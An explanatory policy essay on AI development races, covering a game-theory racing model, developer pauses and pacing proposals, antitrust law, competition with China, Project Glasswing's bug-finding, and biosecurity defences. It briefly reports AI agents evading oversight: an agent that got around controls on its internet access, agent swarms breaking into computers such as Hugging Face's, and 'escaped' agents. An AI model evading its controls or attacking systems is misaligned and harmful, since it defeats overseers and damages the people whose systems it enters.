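The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI turns out well. A winner with a safety level of 0.7, for example, has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

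If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all the teams choose the same level of safety:

*safety = µ ÷ (e × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1*

With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams each choose complete safety, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because lowering safety hurts a team only if it wins. Each of five teams is less likely to win than each of two, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

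Information usually makes things worse too. These figures come from the formulas in the paper, again with µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Suppose the two best teams know each other's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.5. At e = 1 it would do so, because it prefers a roughly even chance of success to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3. The second team would then need a safety level below zero to overtake, so it gives up. The leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster, although it would also have won if both teams had chosen complete safety.

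Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams or building trust between them would help. With five teams that know nothing about capability, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

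In this model, a public ranking of AI systems could be dangerous because it shows developers how close their competitors are. That doesn't mean it would be harmful for developers to inspect each other's safety measures, because Armstrong and colleagues varied only what teams knew about capability. In the two-developer game where customers punish haste, a developer that can see its competitor testing has a good reason to test as well.

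The percentages are not forecasts, because the model is heavily simplified. It has one race and one winner, and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and that more safety always slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that teams need some kinds of safety to make an AI that works at all. For example, an agent that deletes its users' files is unsafe and also hard to sell.

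Competition between AI developers has so far been less final than in this model. Developers release new AI systems every few months, and several developers can earn money at the same time. The model would become more realistic if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a small lead became permanent.

### Does shipping early pay?

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had about 100 million users within about two months. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be the first famous chatbot company. But the setback was temporary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as now winning the AI race and beating OpenAI "at its own game".

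Haste hurt the driverless car company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year, while Cruise's competitor Waymo kept growing. This fits Zuckerberg's view that carelessness is bad for business, although much of the punishment came from a regulator. Everyone could also see what had gone wrong, which may not be possible when an AI agent causes harm.

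In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that a careful developer that stopped alone might simply leave the frontier to less careful ones. The same reasoning applies in the original game, where a developer that tests alone earns 1. Anthropic may have been right about the consequences, but the change shows that competition could weaken a promise even at a developer known for its concern about safety.

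Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause protects OpenAI from losing ground to a careless competitor, but if every developer had one, a single such release could lower standards throughout the industry.

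Testing has also become shorter, according to some testers. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Some dangers take time to find, though faster tests aren't necessarily worse.

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a public letter about the pace of frontier AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The signatories know this pressure first-hand, but they may also find it convenient to blame competition for decisions their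 companies could have made differently.

Soon afterwards, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down on their own. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, adds that the company slowed its wider development work. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around the controls on its internet access. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

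These pauses contradict the claim that no developer can risk stopping while others carry on. But they all followed incidents, and a company whose agents have been breaking into other people's computers has reasons to stop whatever its competitors do. The August pauses were partial and lasted only weeks. Two of the closest competitors also slowed down at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. We don't know whether a developer would wait six months over a danger that only its own staff had noticed.

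### Different races in different industries

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies racing to cut safety is an old problem that is worse in some industries than others. In transport, people can usually trace an accident to a faulty product, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. With social media, even researchers still disagree about the harm. When TikTok became popular, its competitors came under pressure to recommend more videos in their own feeds, regardless of the effect on users.

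The advantage of releasing early is therefore probably small for an AI system that drives a lorry and larger for one that keeps teenagers company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They recommend gathering evidence early in each new industry and setting standards before bad habits become normal. They also point out that transport has had over a century to develop its standards. In the car's early decades, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

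Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want regulators to concentrate on how AI is used, because they think its benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it. This approach works well for races between deployers. A health regulator can require every hospital to meet the same standard, so no hospital gains by skipping a test. But frontier developers race each other before their models reach any particular industry, and the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in also took place at that stage.

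### The September exchange

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed dealing directly with the race between developers. He gave two reasons to act now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

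Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not propose that developers stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

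His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its employees have. They check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Banks in some countries already have supervisors who work inside them.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with the government's help where the law makes this difficult.
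3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The same day, Altman agreed with the need to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

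A developer that knows its competitor is testing still gains by shipping early, so evaluators would not change the original game. They would help if customers punish haste, or if the developers expect to compete for many rounds, because each could then see whether the others were keeping their word. But everyone would have to trust the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that METR is too close to Anthropic. As part of its case, the article says that METR receives money from a charity whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Constantin reports that Sacks also questioned METR's independence.

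Sacks replied to the second step by saying that the developers needed no help from the government. The easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, he wrote, was "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law protects competition, and he told them to stop pretending that they needed relief from it "so you can form a cartel".

If Sacks meant that Anthropic and OpenAI should agree with each other, he was recommending a bargain that antitrust law may forbid. If he meant that each should decide for itself, the law is no obstacle, but each risks losing customers to the other. Sacks could answer that they don't need a formal bargain, because with only two companies at the frontier, one can slow down and see whether the other follows. This is roughly what happened with the evaluators, when Anthropic made its promise first and OpenAI matched it within hours. But a developer gives up much less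 by letting in evaluators than by delaying its best model.

Altman partly agreed with Sacks. He welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for them or for an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Within days he also said OpenAI was already collaborating with Anthropic and Google, Gonzalez reports.

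Karpf objects that the industry should not regulate itself at all. He accepts that an uncontrolled race for customers and investors is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", but he does not think the leading company should decide how fast everyone may go. Amodei himself wrote that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow down, since it would also bind those who refuse to cooperate.

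### What antitrust law permits

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explains, American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their justification, including agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output. They judge many others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could see an agreement to slow down AI as a restriction on output, so its legality may depend on which category the court puts it in.

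An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if its motive is good. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that engineers could not decide for themselves that competition was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

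| What developers do | Likely position under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One developer delays its own model | Lawful |
| Several share technical warnings about attacks or flaws | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Several do safety research together but choose their own release dates | Usually lawful if the benefits to competition outweigh the harm |
| Several agree to delay releases or limit training | Risky, and possibly illegal whatever the reason |
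| Several ask Congress for a law that binds them all | Generally lawful |

Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law would treat an agreement among AI developers to slow down. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers made their position harder by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists first ask whether an agreement reduces output. In his view, they could have proposed joint safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He thinks the law would protect such an agreement as a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports both opinions.

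Clubic also describes a case in which cooperation made products worse. European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them more thoroughly than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. If AI developers set a common safety standard, they could likewise be tempted to agree not to exceed it.

Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with one "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy under which companies can share technical information about cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's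 *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. That policy could be a good model for sharing warnings about rogue agents, but it does not cover agreements about when to release a model.

Accounts differ on how much antitrust protection the developers want. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology companies worry a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

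Official guidance has more support than an exemption. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, notes that it had not replaced them by summer 2026. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about safety agreements, most opposed an exemption and many wanted guidance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition. Another thought developers had already shown they would not protect the public on their own, and preferred regulation before release.

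Guidance from officials would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They say the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. Their main evidence is Amodei's essay and the public replies to it. They will have to prove there was an agreement, and several chief executives saying they like an idea may not amount to one.

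The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This is a problem for opponents of regulation, because if competition punishes the developer that waits, developers can escape through either an agreement among themselves or a rule that applies to all of them. Sacks rejects both the waiver and an approval process. His position still makes sense if lawsuits cost a careless developer more than it gains by shipping early, as with the penalty of more than 1 in the game. Without such a penalty, he has to rely on customers or conscience to restrain developers.

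### Competition with China

Rules for American developers do not bind Chinese ones, so opponents of restrictions argue that slowing down would give China the lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If they are right, even a small chance of losing the race could justify taking large risks.

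The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of an AI race between two countries, built by researchers at Belgium's KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Each country considers how far apart the two are, how much the winner would gain, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and whether there is anything to win. Depending on these factors, both may prefer to pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the other tries to catch up. The more the winner stands to gain, the less room there is for an agreement that both would keep.

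Amodei's essay is mostly about the fourth case. He wants the United States to slow down while restricting China's access to chips and making it harder for Chinese companies to copy American models. The newspaper notes that in the researchers' model, the country that is behind stops trying to catch up when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. By that reasoning, giving China evidence of dangerous incidents might help more than export controls. The controls could still gain time if they slow Chinese developers by more than American developers slow themselves.

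It is uncertain how much time the United States has to spare. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that, since 2023, Chinese models had taken about seven months on average to match the best American ones. In September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for its best open-weight model. Both comparisons leave out models that developers have not released.

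If American developers stopped all work for six months, they could lose most of a seven-month lead. A six-month delay in releasing a finished model would set them back less, because they could train the next one in the meantime. It might also slow Chinese developers who learn by copying American models after release. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions that in April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together against such copying. But users would have to wait, and some might choose a Chinese model instead.

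China also regulates its own AI developers. Since 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, which in practice means they need approval before release. China added rules on labelling AI-generated material in 2025 and on AI that imitates human companionship in July 2026. Its developers have remained competitive under these rules, so requiring approval before release does not necessarily ruin an industry. But the rules mostly concern political content and consumer protection, so they are weak evidence that China would slow the development of its most capable models.

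Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have much reason to race at the expense of safety, because a country that lets hospitals use unreliable AI, for example, mostly harms its own patients. They compare this to nuclear power, which never set off a race like the one over nuclear weapons, and which many countries restricted after accidents frightened their citizens. But their argument excludes military AI and cyberattacks, and the incidents of 2026 show how much that exclusion matters. In the Medicare breach, for example, an American company's model put Australians at risk.

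The two countries would also need a way to check that each was keeping an agreement. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were much harder to detect from a distance. Later they limited missiles that satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that from outside, a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the building could learn more, but both governments would have to let them in.

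Chinese state media criticized Amodei's essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. *China Daily* complained of a club that had written its membership rules before publishing the guest list. Trump said the fear that AI will take over the world is a hoax. But after he met President Xi Jinping that month, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and regular talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

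Such a channel could let one government warn the other about an escaped agent before somebody mistakes it for a deliberate attack, though it does not limit what anyone can build. Amodei proposes four levels of cooperation with China, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and ending with a full pause. The two governments could agree to the ban without settling who is ahead, since an epidemic started by terrorists would threaten both.

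## Limiting access to AI or strengthening defences

If the United States and China both banned the use of AI to make biological weapons, that still would not stop a terrorist who had downloaded an open-weight model. Governments could try to keep dangerous models from terrorists by restricting who may build, sell or download them. Opponents of this approach call it nonproliferation, after the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences that can limit the damage even if attackers get the models.

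Kapoor and Narayanan made the case for resilience in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. Even so, nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such bottleneck because the main techniques are public, and a hostile state can match the best models within months.

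One could object that advanced chips are a bottleneck, since very few factories can make them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure. But a chip shortage mostly limits who can train a frontier model, because running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips.

A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding controls, first restricting open-weight models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps licensing every release. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of limits to say where they would stop. They also think limiting access is a brittle defence, because a single leaked model or cheaper training method could defeat it. A hospital with good backups, by contrast, can recover from ransomware whether or not the attacker used AI.

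This argument works best against people who want to keep an AI ability from ever spreading. A government that only wants three months for testing does not need to control where researchers travel. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this, and say that well-run voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time.

### What makes a measure extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan call some government interventions "extraordinary" and say they need a stronger justification. They give three marks of such a measure:

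1. It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects and not harm that has happened.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

An emergency order blocking a model's release would have all three marks. A law passed by Congress requiring tests before release would have the first two. So would a law requiring companies to check their customers' DNA orders for dangerous sequences, yet Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of such orders. They could reply that these checks leave the public free to use AI. Their marks are therefore more useful for judging how much justification a measure needs than for separating resilience from restriction.

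### Encryption and bug-finding tools

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of a mistaken limit is the one on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In the 1990s the American government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to get around the encryption, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

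The controls also caused harm even after they ended. American companies had built deliberately weak encryption for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

But encryption is a convenient example for Kapoor and Narayanan, because it mostly protects people. Their other precedent, the fuzzer, is closer to AI. It feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but software companies had better access to their own code. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already absorbed "superhuman" bug-finding without limiting it. They admit that the early internet was rough, that 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline, and that government action might have reduced the harm.

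A person usually has to work out how to turn a crash found by a fuzzer into an attack. The newest AI models can also do much of that work, so the precedent of fuzzers covers only part of what they do. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that limiting such abilities would be counterproductive unless the balance between attackers and defenders changed. In 2026, they accepted that AI might upset that balance and that limits might help in the short run.

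### Dangers that nobody expected

Their essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises the "normal technology" view and finds that it fits the economic evidence so far, but he asks what happens if it is wrong. He writes that cars changed the world, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

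Kapoor and Narayanan summarise him as arguing that AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling the models. They complain that he does not say which restrictions he has in mind.

Unforeseen dangers are a problem for resilience because a hospital cannot install a defence against an attack nobody has thought of, though general precautions such as backups and spare staff still help. Officials who want to limit access to a model have a similar problem, because they need to know which model to hold back. They could delay every frontier model, but this would help only if somebody found the danger during the delay.

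Someone can reject the tool view without supporting limits on access to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the original essay, calls the idea that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong". It still accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be right, because stronger attackers make it more important not to slow down defenders.

### How much time a limit buys

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

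The lag can be shorter for particular tasks. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Users can also remove GLM-5.2's safety controls. AISI has warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, The Decoder reports.

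These estimates mostly compare models after their release. Holding a model back might gain more time than the estimates indicate, because competitors could not copy it. Graphistry suspects that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 partly by copying two American models, which would make this effect important. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has confirmed the suspicion.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to try to strengthen defences. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic did not release it to the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple and Google, so that they could repair important software first.

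The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But the volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down.

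The table covers flaws of all severities that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers. The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security group, and the November figures from a dashboard published by Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

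The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers fixed about 100 a month between the two dates, and at that rate they would need almost four more years to clear it. The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. Also, almost two thirds of the reports went out without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist.

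False reports also waste defenders' time. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public register, while the company claims 629. He thinks the project is shifting work onto the volunteers it promised to help. In October Anthropic started a scanning service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*.

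Companies with paid staff and control over their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that was already on general sale. So defenders can fix flaws within a few months, but only if someone has the time and authority to do it.

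It is less clear how much the limit kept from attackers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had. But Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with an older Claude model, and AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. These results suggest a real advance, although they don't compare Mythos Preview with every model available at the time.

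Garrity also notes that attackers have exploited almost none of the published flaws. This could mean that the early repairs worked, that the flaws were not very useful to criminals, or that the attacks have yet to come.

### Schools, hospitals and small agencies

A software patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later a worm called WannaCry used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Many of the affected computers still lacked the patch. Since the patch already existed, the hospitals needed people to update old machines, not a better way to find flaws. Some of those machines ran medical equipment that staff could not easily switch off.

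Organisations are still slow to patch their software. The ratings company Moody's found in October 2026 that flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, though most of the flaws it had reported were still open at the time. Two weeks to write a repair and three months to install it would take up almost all of the four-month lag, even with no other delays.

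Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They want these organisations to have their defences tested with the help of AI, and they want experts to be rewarded for finding flaws in more than technology companies' products. They consider Glasswing important but insufficient.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in healthcare and energy. Applicants had to meet security requirements before they could use the model, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) explains. These requirements are sensible because a thief could steal access from a careless hospital, but they exclude the organisations that most need help. A school with one part-time technician mainly benefits when its suppliers fix their products and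 the updates install automatically.

Patching prevents only some attacks. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) cites a 2025 Verizon report in which about one in five incidents began with an attacker exploiting a flaw. Many others start with a stolen password or a deceptive email. Extra login checks and tested backups help against these attacks too, and a school can introduce them without waiting for anyone to find a bug.

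### Biological weapons

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biology. AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and the practical skill to use them. Governments can make these harder to acquire whether or not the attacker uses AI.

The best evidence on practical skill is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. In mid-2025 it gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling the work needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

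This supports the view that information alone does not make someone a competent virologist. But so few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or having nearly tripled it. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, though chance could explain the difference.

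The trial also covered only novices using models from mid-2025. GPT-6 Astra, which came out over a year later, far exceeded OpenAI's expert-level threshold on written virology questions, so the trial is a poor basis for assuming newer models are harmless. A trained biologist with one gap in their knowledge might benefit more than a novice who has trouble with every step.

Screening DNA orders is a promising defence because it applies at a physical bottleneck of a kind AI lacks. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But screening needs to become much more reliable. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

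Screening may also have to change because of AI. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. An update to the software then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that defences against existing bioterrorism would also work against AI-enabled bioterrorism. The Microsoft result suggests this is true only if somebody keeps the defences up to date. The Microsoft researchers warned the screening companies before publishing, so in this case withholding information gave defenders time to improve.

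### Who will build the defences?

Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience would need funding from legislators, cooperation from agencies, and somebody to pass warnings quickly to thousands of local organisations. They admit that the American federal government is not known for doing this well, and that its work on resilience so far has been "underwhelming". Limits on access are tempting partly because a president can impose them quickly and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

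This is the most serious weakness in their position. It would be unfair to compare resilience under a good government with limits under a bad one. If Congress never pays for better hospital security, telling it to choose resilience over limits could leave hospitals with neither. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that limits without resilience only postpone the problem, and that the damage will be greater when the limits fail. They are probably right about software, where open-weight models have been catching up within months. But limits also require competent officials, who would have to identify dangerous models and persuade other countries to cooperate.

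Relying on resilience also shifts costs to the public. When a developer has to delay a model, the developer and its customers bear most of the cost, but if it releases the model and hospitals have to strengthen their defences, patients and taxpayers pay for a risk they did not create. A government could keep the models available without making the public pay for these defences by charging frontier developers a fee and spending it on hospital security.

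### When limits help defences

Suppose a new AI model can break into 1,000 hospitals through a flaw they all share. The developer warns the hospitals, and they start fixing the flaw. If the developer releases the model immediately, attackers will be ready to exploit the flaw in one month. If it holds the model back for four months, attackers will be ready in five.

| Hospitals repaired each month | Exposed if the model is released immediately | Exposed if the model is held back | Hospitals the limit protects |
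|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 900 | 80 |
| 200 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When hospitals repair slowly, limiting access and spending more on repairs are complements, because each makes the other more useful. At 200 repairs a month, the two together protect everyone, though neither would alone. At 1,000 repairs a month, the hospitals are safe before attackers are ready. Strong defences then substitute for the limit, which adds nothing, and the developer might as well release the model.

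A limit can also hinder defences. Suppose hospitals need the new model to repair 200 systems a month, and the limit keeps it from them too. If they manage only 40 a month without it, 800 will still be exposed after five months, as many as if there had been no limit. Kapoor and Narayanan's encryption example illustrates this risk. Glasswing avoids some of this risk by giving defenders access first, although the best protected organisations benefit most.

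Four months may be enough time to repair a browser, but it is too short to protect a population from a new virus. The first covid-19 vaccines were approved in late 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was unusually fast, and most people waited longer for a dose. If releasing a model's weights could help a novice start an epidemic, a short delay would allow time only for quicker defences, such as better DNA screening. The developer would have to keep the model closed until those defences worked, and other developers would have to do the same.

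## What governments have done and what followed

In 2025 and 2026 the American federal government mostly followed the view that AI is just a tool to be left alone, while several states and the European Union made rules for AI developers. Neither approach has been in place long, but events have already tested some of each side's arguments.

### The attempt to stop state laws

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have blocked existing and new state AI laws with no federal oversight to replace them, which, as Hung (2026) points out, goes much further than settling conflicts between states. The moratorium covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so a state could not have enforced a law written for hiring software. Such a law regulates how the software is used, and Perault and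 most other advocates say they accept rules of that kind.

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. A second attempt to pass a moratorium, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

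Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

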